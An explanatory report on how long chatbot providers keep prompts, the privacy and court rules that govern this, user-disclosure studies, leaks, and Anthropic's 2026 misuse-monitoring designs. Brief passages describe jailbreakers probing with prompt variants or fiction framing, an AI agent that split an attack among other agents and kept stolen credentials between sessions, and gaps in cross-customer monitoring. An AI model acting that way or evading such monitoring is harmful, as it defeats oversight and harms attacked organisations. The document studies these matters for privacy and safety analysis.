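A chat kept for security can have a different retention period from one kept for history or training. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the company's retention periods by product. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, give the periods for Google's Gemini and for unflagged chats with Anthropic's Claude. The table's other rows come from Anthropic's privacy pages and OpenAI's help pages as they stood in 2025. Each row has a date because companies change these terms often.

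| Record | Product | Published period | Main purpose | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | ChatGPT, personal account | Until the user deletes it | History | June 2025 |
| Ordinary chat | Gemini | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user chooses | History | May 2025 |
| Chat, training allowed | Claude | 5 years | Training | September 2025 |
| Chat, training refused | Claude | 30 days | Running the service | September 2025 |
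| Deleted chat | ChatGPT | Up to 30 more days | Deletion period | June 2025 |
| Temporary chat | ChatGPT | Up to 30 days | Security | 2025 |
| Chat read by a reviewer | Gemini | 3 years, detached from the account | Quality checks | May 2025 |
| Flagged chat | Claude | Up to 2 years | Security | 2025 |
| Safety scores | Claude | Up to 7 years | Security | 2025 |
| Business prompts | OpenAI's API | 30 days in logs | Security | June 2025 |
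| Business prompts, zero data retention | OpenAI's API | Not stored | None | June 2025 |

The 30 days start at different points for different users. OpenAI removes a business customer's prompt from its logs 30 days after receiving it, but for a ChatGPT user the 30 days start when she deletes the chat. If the tenant deletes her boiler letter after two years, OpenAI has it for two years and a month. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the employer's administrators decide how long to keep chats, so an employee may not be able to shorten the period.

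A Claude user who opts out of training reduces the retention period from five years to 30 days, but a flag can extend it to two years. In the earlier invented example, 49,995 harmless prompts were flagged each day. A provider that kept them for two years would hold about 36 million at any time, compared with 1.5 million if it deleted them after 30 days.

Safety scores take up little space and reveal less than the text of the prompts, which may be why Anthropic keeps them longest. They also let a provider notice an attacker who spreads a search over seven weeks, as in the earlier example, even after it has deleted the first prompts. But once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether the score was right. A nurse with a high score from three years ago could not point to the conversation that would explain it.

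OpenAI's list gives no maximum for how long the company keeps deleted chats for legal or security reasons. One exception to zero data retention is a separate rule that Anthropic adopted in 2026 for its most capable models.

### Reading 28 policies

King and colleagues at Stanford University studied what users could learn from the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links and opened a new account with each chatbot to find the documents a user would see. This gave them 28 documents, including FAQs. They labelled the passages by hand, using categories drawn mostly from California's privacy law, and a second person checked each document. They did not use language models for this because the models might make mistakes.

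The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice inside the chatbot because the company's written policies did not mention AI training. The companies' main policies were rarely complete, and the researchers had to read six documents to understand OpenAI's practices.

The study's text and summary table seem inconsistent about retention. According to the text, every company appears to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. The table marks only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. The most likely explanation is that the table describes ordinary chats, while the text also covers smaller collections kept for special purposes. A reader who saw only the table could wrongly conclude that Google, Anthropic and Microsoft eventually delete everything.

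The study covers companies' written policies, which can differ from their practices. On 13 May 2025, the month of the researchers' snapshot, a court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats that it had promised in its policy to delete. That order has since ended. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had agreed, but it now trains on users' chats unless they refuse. Anthropic made this change during the study, and King and colleagues included it, but the company has since revised its privacy policy, most recently in September 2026.

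### European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to chatbots offered to people in the EU even if the company is elsewhere. The United Kingdom has a similar law. Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful basis for each purpose, so a basis for storing a chat in the user's history does not automatically cover keeping it for security or training.

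To justify storing prompts for security, a provider would probably rely on "legitimate interests". The provider must have a genuine interest, the storage must be necessary for it, and the user's interests must not outweigh it. The regulation's preamble gives preventing fraud and protecting networks as examples, so detecting misuse of a chatbot should qualify. Showing that the storage is necessary is harder, especially for millions of chats that no filter flagged.

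The GDPR also sets stricter conditions for processing data about health, religion, sex life and some other subjects. A provider can't meet them by citing legitimate interests. It can rely on explicit consent, but a user can't consent for the brother whose illness she describes. Nor can a provider separate such chats from the others without first processing them. If regulators applied these conditions strictly to every stored prompt, general security logs would be hard to run lawfully.

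Two other principles limit what a provider keeps. Data minimisation means collecting only the data needed for a purpose, and storage limitation means keeping it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Neither sets a number of days, so the provider has to justify the period it chooses. If 95% of its misuse investigations used only chats less than 60 days old, it could defend keeping chats for 60 days fairly easily, but it would need a strong reason to keep everyone's chats for two years to help with the other 5%.

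Users can also demand a copy of their data, which the provider must normally supply within a month. This probably includes flags and safety scores as well as chats. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data, and a score attached to an account seems similar. A provider can withhold some material to protect trade secrets or other people's rights, and might argue that disclosing scores would help attackers. But an attacker who had to wait a month for each score would learn much more slowly than one who sees immediately whether a prompt was blocked.

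The right to have data erased has exceptions, including one for data needed in legal claims and one for legal duties under the law of the EU or a member state. An American court order does not by itself fit the second exception, so a company that operates in both places can face conflicting demands.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems that companies or public bodies use for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or that are built into certain regulated products such as medical devices. They must be able to record events automatically. Both the company that makes the system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly privacy law, provides otherwise.

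An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

An ordinary chatbot that helps with letters and homework is not high-risk, so these logging duties do not apply to it. Its provider must tell people they are talking to a machine, and companies that develop the largest models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. None of these duties sets a minimum period for keeping everyone's chats. A provider that stores ordinary chats for two years therefore cannot cite the AI Act's six-month rule as its reason.

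The same model can still become part of a high-risk system. If the recruiter in the earlier example uses such a system to score job applicants, the logging duties will apply, and the records might help trace an instruction hidden in a CV. The Act requires logs of events relevant to risks and to monitoring the system, but for most high-risk systems it does not explicitly require every prompt to be logged in full.

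### American privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy law for consumers. California passed the strongest state law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, and King and colleagues count 19 other states that have passed privacy laws since it took effect in 2020. Californians can ask a company what data it has collected about them, have that data corrected or deleted, and limit the use of sensitive data. The law does not prohibit companies from collecting personal data.

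California also requires a company to state how long it intends to keep each category of data, or how it will decide, and not to keep data longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. Letting companies state only how they will decide leaves room for vague answers. Meta, for example, told users it would keep information for as long as it needed to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests, which did not let users work out when their data would be deleted.

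The right to deletion has exceptions for security and legal duties, so a provider may refuse to delete a flagged chat that it still needs for an investigation. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248, or 98%, "in whole or in part". This figure combines full and partial deletions, so we can't tell from it how often OpenAI kept some of the data.

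### The New York Times and the deleted chats

American courts can override all of these periods. Once a company faces a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence, including data it would normally delete. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

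In January 2025 OpenAI opposed the newspaper's request for an order to preserve chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued an order on 13 May requiring OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete from that date, including chats that users had deleted themselves. Wang refused to reconsider on 16 May.

The reasons she gave are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). She found that OpenAI's argument assumed that deleted and retained chats were essentially alike, so that losing some would not distort a sample. But people who use a chatbot to read articles behind a paywall might be more likely to delete the evidence. Suppose a fifth of users' chats are deleted, and 6% of those reproduce an article, compared with 2% of the rest. The true rate is

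0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%,

but a sample of the retained chats would give 2%. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Wang considered it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate or whether such a bias existed. She therefore had OpenAI keep everything in the meantime, since nobody could recover the chats later.

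The order covered most API customers, ChatGPT's free and paid personal plans, and its Team plan for small businesses. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or customers with zero data retention. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein also refused to overrule the order.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that the court approved on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except chats that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains named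 by the publishers, wherever the users were.

Later that month OpenAI said it was still storing data from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could access it. The period probably begins in April because chats deleted up to 30 days before the May order had not yet been erased.

Whether OpenAI kept a deleted chat depended on when the user deleted it and where she was, though she had no reason to think about either. If the tenant deleted her letter on 1 April 2025, OpenAI should have erased it by 1 May. If she deleted it on 20 May, OpenAI should have erased it by 19 June, but the order required the company to keep it. OpenAI would have been free to delete it after 26 September if she was in London, but it would have remained in the legal store if she was in Chicago.

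### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine the logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, in May 2025 they first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. The two sides later settled on a sample of 20 million but disagreed about how much of it OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and provide only the relevant conversations.

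On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to provide the whole sample because she reasoned that even conversations without any of the publishers' text could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three protections she considered sufficient: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the sample.

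A small sample of an enormous collection can still reach many people. If the collection held 20 billion conversations, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. For someone with 500 conversations, the chance that at least one was included is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample excluded business and API customers and came from December 2022 to November 2024, so it could not contain any conversation written while the preservation order was in force. That order made OpenAI keep chats that users wanted deleted, while the second order made it share older chats that it still had, although Malkin (2026), in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*, treats the two as parts of one ruling.

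Stein upheld the second order on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it complied. On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

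In a motion of 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, had continued deleting them after the May 2025 order, and had removed so much from the sample of 20 million conversations that it was unusable. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the newspaper of trying to invade users' privacy.

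OpenAI's chronology of the case lists no decision on that motion up to the end of October 2026. It does list a 6 August order dismissing some of the newspaper's claims. As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main copyright questions without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

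Whoever is right about the deletions, the motion gives other companies a reason to keep more chats than they need. A company that keeps deleting chats on schedule after it is sued risks losing part of its case, while one that stores them pays for storage and can be ordered to share them. It is therefore safest for companies to delete chats before anyone has a legal claim on them.

Anthropic is affected as well as OpenAI, since music publishers suing it obtained five million conversations. Bloomberg Law says a court forced Anthropic to provide them, but OpenAI says Anthropic was willing.

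### Who else can ask for a chat?

American investigators can use a subpoena, a formal demand that often needs no judge's approval, to get an account holder's name, email address and payment details. To get the conversations themselves, they normally need a search warrant, which a judge issues only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. OpenAI calls the first a non-content request and the second a content request. Under rules in force since January 2026, OpenAI gives user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

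Investigators can also stop a deletion before they have a warrant. Anthropic says an American agency may ask it to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency obtains the necessary papers. The request does not entitle the agency to see the data, but it preserves chats that might otherwise be deleted before the warrant arrives.

The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024, late 2025 and early 2026. The numbers in brackets are requests for which OpenAI disclosed data. It has not listed these numbers for 2026.

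| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July to December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Both main kinds of request grew about elevenfold in 18 months, much faster than ChatGPT's audience, but the totals are still tiny. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts, or about one for every eight million of the 700 million users it reported that August. American national security requests are counted separately, and OpenAI is allowed to publish only a range for them, which was 0 to 249 for that half-year.

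OpenAI made about 200 referrals to the police on its own initiative from July to September 2026, more than the 146 content requests it received in the previous six months. A user worried about the police therefore has more reason to think about the provider's own monitoring than about warrants, although the chance of either is very small.

People in private lawsuits can also request users' conversations. OpenAI (2026) says it reviews civil subpoenas and, where legally possible and appropriate, notifies users before disclosing their data. Whether it must hand over conversations may depend on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that generally stops communication services from disclosing users' messages. For email, courts have usually read the law to mean that a civil subpoena to the provider is not enough, so someone in a private lawsuit has to get the messages from the user.

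In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep the shooter's chats sealed. According to CityNews, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This is narrower than a ruling that the Act does not apply, so another company could still make a better argument that it does. The 90-day preservation requests that Anthropic describes come from the same Act, so in practice providers already follow parts of it. If courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, users will lose a protection they have for email.

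A short retention period at the provider doesn't protect a chat that the user still has, because the police and opposing lawyers often don't need the provider to get it. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega reports that the police often find the conversations on a suspect's phone, which many people agree to let them search. It cites a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot records in 12 public court cases over two years. When a teenager sued technology companies over harm he attributed to social media, the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had discussed a possible settlement with his father.

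### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

Privilege keeps some conversations out of evidence even when a copy exists. In the United States, it protects confidential conversations between clients and lawyers, and the related work-product rule covers material prepared for a lawsuit. A person who asks a chatbot about her legal position may assume that similar rules apply.

In February 2026, a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that documents a defendant had created with Claude were neither privileged nor work product. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was a finance executive facing criminal charges who later gave the documents to his lawyer. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that one factor was the provider's privacy policy, which made it less reasonable to expect confidentiality because it allowed the company to collect and use what people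 typed.

A federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to trade secrets in the case that gives Mondaq's article its title. A woman claimed that OpenAI had copied ideas she developed in its chatbot. The judge dismissed her claim in January 2026, partly because she had voluntarily shared the ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them secret.

Neither decision binds courts elsewhere. The California ruling did not cover business products whose contracts promise confidentiality and no training on customers' chats, so a company using one might have a stronger claim that its information remained secret. Lawyers could argue that scanning chats for misuse should not destroy confidentiality, since email providers scan messages for spam and people still send privileged letters by email. This argument would help someone whose lawyer had told her to use the chatbot more than someone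 who, like Heppner, consulted it on his own.

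## What harm can stored prompts do?

The harm a stored prompt can do depends largely on what the user typed. Providers rarely let outsiders read real conversations, so much of the evidence comes from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic also used to tune its filters. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gathered its conversations, about a million of them, by giving people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats.

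### What people tell chatbots

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, only one from each network address so that heavy users would not dominate. A commercial detector from Microsoft found personal data in more than 70% of them. It checked for more than 20 kinds of data, but most of what it found was names of people and organisations. Some of those names may have belonged to fictional characters, and the software sometimes misidentified code as a web address.

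The 70% figure therefore counts conversations containing something that looks like a personal detail, whether or not anyone would mind its exposure. *Privacy in the Era of Large Language Models* (More, 2025), a thesis by one of the study's lead authors, says that more than 70% of the conversations contained "sensitive information", which is a stronger claim than the study supports.

The researchers also had GPT-4 label conversations on sensitive topics. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a topic that ordinary categories of personal data do not cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Health care came up in 4.1%, and politics or religion in 0.7%. When the researchers checked samples by hand, an average of 87% of the labels were correct. Their definition of "sensitive" was broad enough to include schoolwork and fan fiction.

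Automatic detectors missed much of this. A rule-based program had already removed some personal data from WildChat, but it often overlooked details in an unusual format. The second detector found many of those, but it had no category for a question about how much cannabis to put in a drink, or for private messages that a user had pasted in. Every string it labelled as a bank account number was something else, usually an access token, which works like a password for software. A thief could use such a token without knowing anything about its owner.

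The detector also found personal details in routine tasks, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, probably because people paste in whole documents without removing the names.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat's users were probably more technical than average and included many unusually heavy users. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used the service to hide from OpenAI, which would inflate the dataset's share of sexual material and jailbreaks.

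Studies of other conversations also found that people often reveal personal information. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 51% of participants' conversations about health contained personal data, as did more than half of those about mental health. When people used ChatGPT as a companion, they revealed something personal in over 35% of their turns, compared with 18% to 20% when they wanted advice or help with a task.

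*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that a language model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages. This is compatible with the 70% figure for WildChat because a conversation usually contains several messages. If each message independently had a 34.5% chance of containing personal information, a three-message conversation would have a 72% chance. Only about 2% of the messages with personal information were categorized as personal identifiers. Most of the rest would still reveal something about the user even if a program removed every name and telephone number.

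### Why removing a name may not be enough

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about a lethal dose of a painkiller. She names her hospital and mentions that she works nights on the children's ward, moved from Portugal and has twins. The provider removes her name and email address before storing the conversation. The hospital employs 2,000 nurses, of whom 1 in 20 works nights on that ward, 1 in 25 came from Portugal and 1 in 40 has twins. If these facts are independent, the expected number of nurses who fit all of them is

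2,000 × 1/20 × 1/25 × 1/40 = 0.1.

She is probably the only person who fits the description, so a colleague could recognise her at once and might draw the wrong conclusion from her question.

A stranger would once have needed hours of searching to do the same. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes software that automates the work. A language model picks out identifying details from a person's writing, a search finds people with similar details, and a model compares the best candidates. An AI agent with internet access identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in interviews conducted by an Anthropic chatbot.

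In larger tests that matched pairs of online profiles, the best result was 68% recall at 90% precision. If 1,000 people each had a profile to find, the software would correctly identify 680 of them and name the wrong person about 76 times. Anyone who treated its output as proof would therefore connect some people to conversations they never had. Older methods found almost nobody at that precision. The software needs other writing by or about the person, so someone with little public presence is safer.

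### Exposed databases

The largest of the recent leaks involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*, a security researcher gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because the developer had set up the app's database incorrectly. The messages included questions about painless suicide and making methamphetamine. The researcher examined about a million messages to confirm his finding.

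The researcher also scanned 200 apps and found similar faults in 103 of them, according to Mynavi News' *AIチャットアプリから3億件のメッセージ流出、2500万人以上に影響* (2026). The developer of Chat & Ask AI got in touch and fixed the fault in its app within hours.

In August 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found an open data store belonging to 302.ai, another service that gives access to many companies' models. Cybernews' *AI aggregator leak exposed sex doll support chats and 18 million files* reports that it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, some of which contained home addresses and birth dates. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that 302.ai closed the store about a month later. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied the files but could not rule it out.

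Both companies sat between the user and the model provider and kept their own copies of the prompts. Those copies would still have leaked even if OpenAI or Anthropic had deleted the same prompts after 30 days or never stored them. Model providers have had security lapses too. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found an open database at DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot company, with more than a million log entries, some containing chat history.

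The two apps appear to have exposed ordinary chat histories and files, and none of these reports attributes the exposure to records kept for detecting misuse. The incidents therefore show how much a leaked log can reveal, but they are poor evidence of how much risk security logging adds.

### Trackers on chatbot websites

Some prompts reach other companies as soon as the user submits them. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026, 25 of them general and 17 for health, law or education. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers, which are scripts that measure visits or help target advertising. Nine sent the exact wording of prompts.

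The trackers mostly recorded page titles, as they do on any website. Many chatbots give each conversation its own page and a title that summarises the user's question, so a tracker that routinely counts page visits also receives that summary. Other leaks exposed the prompt itself. You.com put the whole prompt in the page's address, and on two sites a Microsoft tool that records visitors' sessions read the prompt from the text box before the site had given the conversation a title.

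Of the 21 sites, 15 sent an outside company both the user's email address, sometimes scrambled, and something about the conversation. AI Lawyer, a legal chatbot, sent both in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Health chatbots sent out the exact wording of a test prompt about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

Bekos and colleagues accepted all cookies, used free accounts and tested from one place in the United States, so users elsewhere or with stricter settings may have had less data exposed. ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers that received conversation titles. An earlier study, *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 chatbots with a question about pregnancy tests. Three sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft's recording tool, though private chat modes greatly reduced tracking.

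Abuse monitoring did not cause these leaks. Deleting every security log would not stop the trackers from receiving the same titles, and a provider could remove the trackers without losing any ability to find attackers.

### Staff, reuse and false suspicion

Security logging gives some employees and contractors a reason to read prompts, and one of them could look up a former partner or sell what they find. No well-documented case of such abuse at a chatbot company seems to have become public, but in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women. Restricting access and recording who opens each file make such abuse harder, but outsiders have little way of checking how well a chatbot provider applies these safeguards.

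A company can also use text for a purpose its users did not expect. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) recounts accusations that Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, revealed people's addresses and bank details from private messages in its training data. The chatbot's developer had collected the messages through an app that offered to analyse relationships. A security flag can lead to reuse too, since Anthropic may use flagged chats even if the user has refused training. So can a court order, whatever the company's reason for keeping the records.

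False suspicion is the harm most directly connected with misuse detection. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported an example that didn't involve a chatbot. A father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse wanted a doctor to see it. Google's software flagged the picture as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account, which held years of his emails and photographs.

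The bans that Anthropic reversed on appeal are the best available sign of similar mistakes with chatbots, but their number doesn't show whether anyone suffered more than the temporary loss of an account.

### Do people hold back?

A user who expects a stranger to read her prompt might leave out the medicine she takes and get a worse answer, or she might not ask at all. Monitoring would then have harmed her even if no log ever leaked.

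*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which more than 80% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They rated these conversations as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 chatbot users in the UK. Only 40% had heard that a company's staff might read chats, though 91% thought it possible. About a quarter were quite or very concerned about staff reading chats, while 63% were that concerned about a cyberattack exposing them. When the researchers described information as relevant to a task, 21% were not at all willing to share their medical history, and 93% said the same about bank details.

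In Malki and colleagues' survey, 27% of respondents said they had removed sensitive information from a prompt, compared with half in Grosse and Ebert's survey. The two surveys may have asked the question differently or reached different kinds of users, so neither figure reliably measures what people in general do.

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support. Ten said they took precautions, such as withholding or disguising details. The other eleven took none, because they trusted the company, thought precautions were useless or wanted their data to help others. Seven of the 21 wrongly believed that American medical privacy law protected their chats.

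One woman asked a chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. This helped her feel less exposed, but jailbreakers also present their requests as fiction. A filter trained to recognise that trick might be more likely to flag someone who is only trying to protect her privacy.

These are all people's own accounts of their attitudes and habits, whereas Nezhad and colleagues observed behaviour. Ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as writing emails and summarising documents, without knowing that the study was about privacy. At first they paid little attention to the personal details in the material. In a second session, a panel showed them the names, addresses and similar details in each message before they sent it, and they did more to protect them. The group was tiny and the details were invented, but the result suggests that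 people often share information because they don't notice it.

The panel never told the students that anyone would review their messages, so the study did not test whether expecting review stops people from asking about health, law or security. The closest evidence comes from research on government surveillance. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, although reading those articles was legal. A chatbot's answer, unlike an encyclopaedia article, depends on what the user reveals, so people might react to monitoring by giving chatbots fewer details instead of avoiding them.

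A provider could test this by showing a random group of users a notice that staff may read flagged chats, then comparing how often they and other users ask about such subjects. Without that test, the size of the effect on chatbot users is unknown. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that disclosure became more common over time, but people might have disclosed even more without monitoring.

### Why flagged prompts may be the riskiest

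For a Claude user who has refused training, a flag can extend the retention period from 30 days to two years. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of copying everything in the store. The chance of losing a particular chat is then

1 − 0.99^(30/365) ≈ 0.08% over 30 days, and 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2% over two years.

Flagging the chat makes it about 24 times as likely to be stolen. The increase would be much smaller for a user who keeps her chat history for years anyway.

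Flagged chats may also be more embarrassing than average. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that sexual material was common in jailbreaks, role-play and stories. Some jailbreakers in their sample tried to get other people's phone numbers or home addresses, so the records may contain the names of their intended victims.

A flag also adds an accusation to the stored prompt. The theft of a question about poisons might worry its author, but a label such as "biological weapons" would give a blackmailer much more to work with. An employer or police officer who saw the label might give it too much weight, since most flags may be false alarms. Reviewers might do the same if they see the label before they read the conversation.

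The flagged store has one advantage: it is smaller. In the earlier invented example of a large service, two years of flagged prompts would total about 43 million, while 30 days of all prompts would total 3 billion. A provider can more easily protect the smaller store strictly, for example by requiring a second employee's approval to open a file.

It could also delete the label and the extra copy once a reviewer dismisses a case. But the 50 reviewers in that example could read only 6% of each day's flags. Unless software cleared the rest or the retention period were shorter, about 47,000 harmless prompts a day would keep their labels for two years without anyone checking them.

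## Can misuse be detected without keeping readable prompts?

A provider that stores no prompts can't leak them, but it also loses the ability to search them for patterns of misuse. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this problem with businesses that wanted to use their most capable models without having their text stored. Anthropic decided in June that it had to keep the text, but by September it was promising a system in which customers would keep it instead.

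### Anthropic's 30-day rule

A provider still keeps some records under zero data retention. For its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic processes prompts in real time and does not store them after the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Under similar agreements for businesses that build on its models, Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it has a record of the flags but usually not of the text that caused them.

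On 9 June 2026 Anthropic made an exception to its data retention rules for two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Fable generally and limits Mythos to approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company would keep prompts and answers from both for at least 30 days, and no workspace with access to these models could have zero data retention. The rule also covered customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It did not affect personal accounts, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

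Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two kinds of attack as reasons for the rule. Someone looking for a jailbreak may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. Larger operations, such as espionage or data extortion, may be visible only across many requests.

Hundreds of variations sent in one afternoon would probably cause a burst of flags, which Anthropic could see in the classifier results it already kept. An operation split into harmless-looking pieces might cause none, so it is the better argument for keeping text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated parts of an attack on about 50 organisations to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

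Anthropic also promised that, by default, none of its employees could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after software flagged it, and a log they could not alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless its software had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

Many businesses accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, for reasons described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A business that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some businesses must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If Anthropic's reviewers are not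 allowed to read the documents of a law firm's clients, even a complete record of what they opened would not help the firm.

Anthropic had expected this. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes a report in which the company predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and in August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models.

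### Moving the logs to the customer

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring but changes where the text is stored. After the model answers, software moves a record of the exchange to the customer's cloud storage, encrypts it with a key the customer controls and deletes the temporary copy. Monitoring software later checks the stored records together for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or requests made with stolen credentials. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case for the customer's security team.

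The prompts therefore still exist, and "zero data retention" here describes only what Anthropic keeps. According to Metz, customers using the Mythos and Fable models must keep prompts and answers for 30 days, as before, but in their own cloud accounts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the encrypted records may also include the model's reasoning.

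A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that it gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged conversations, and that the customer's team reviews those conversations and reports back to Anthropic. But Exame reports that the customer's staff cannot read the safety records directly. Both accounts could be right if staff use the ID numbers to find the conversations in the customer's other logs. A customer without such logs might then receive an alert it could not investigate.

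Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the text. This works well for stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to find the thief. It works less well if the customer's own managers are responsible, since the full alert goes to them. Anthropic could presumably suspend the account, but would have to decide without reading what they wrote.

Separate stores may also make some attackers harder to find. Someone using credentials stolen from five companies would leave evidence in five stores, each with a different key. Anthropic could compare the alerts, but it is unclear whether its software could find a pattern too weak to raise an alert at any one company.

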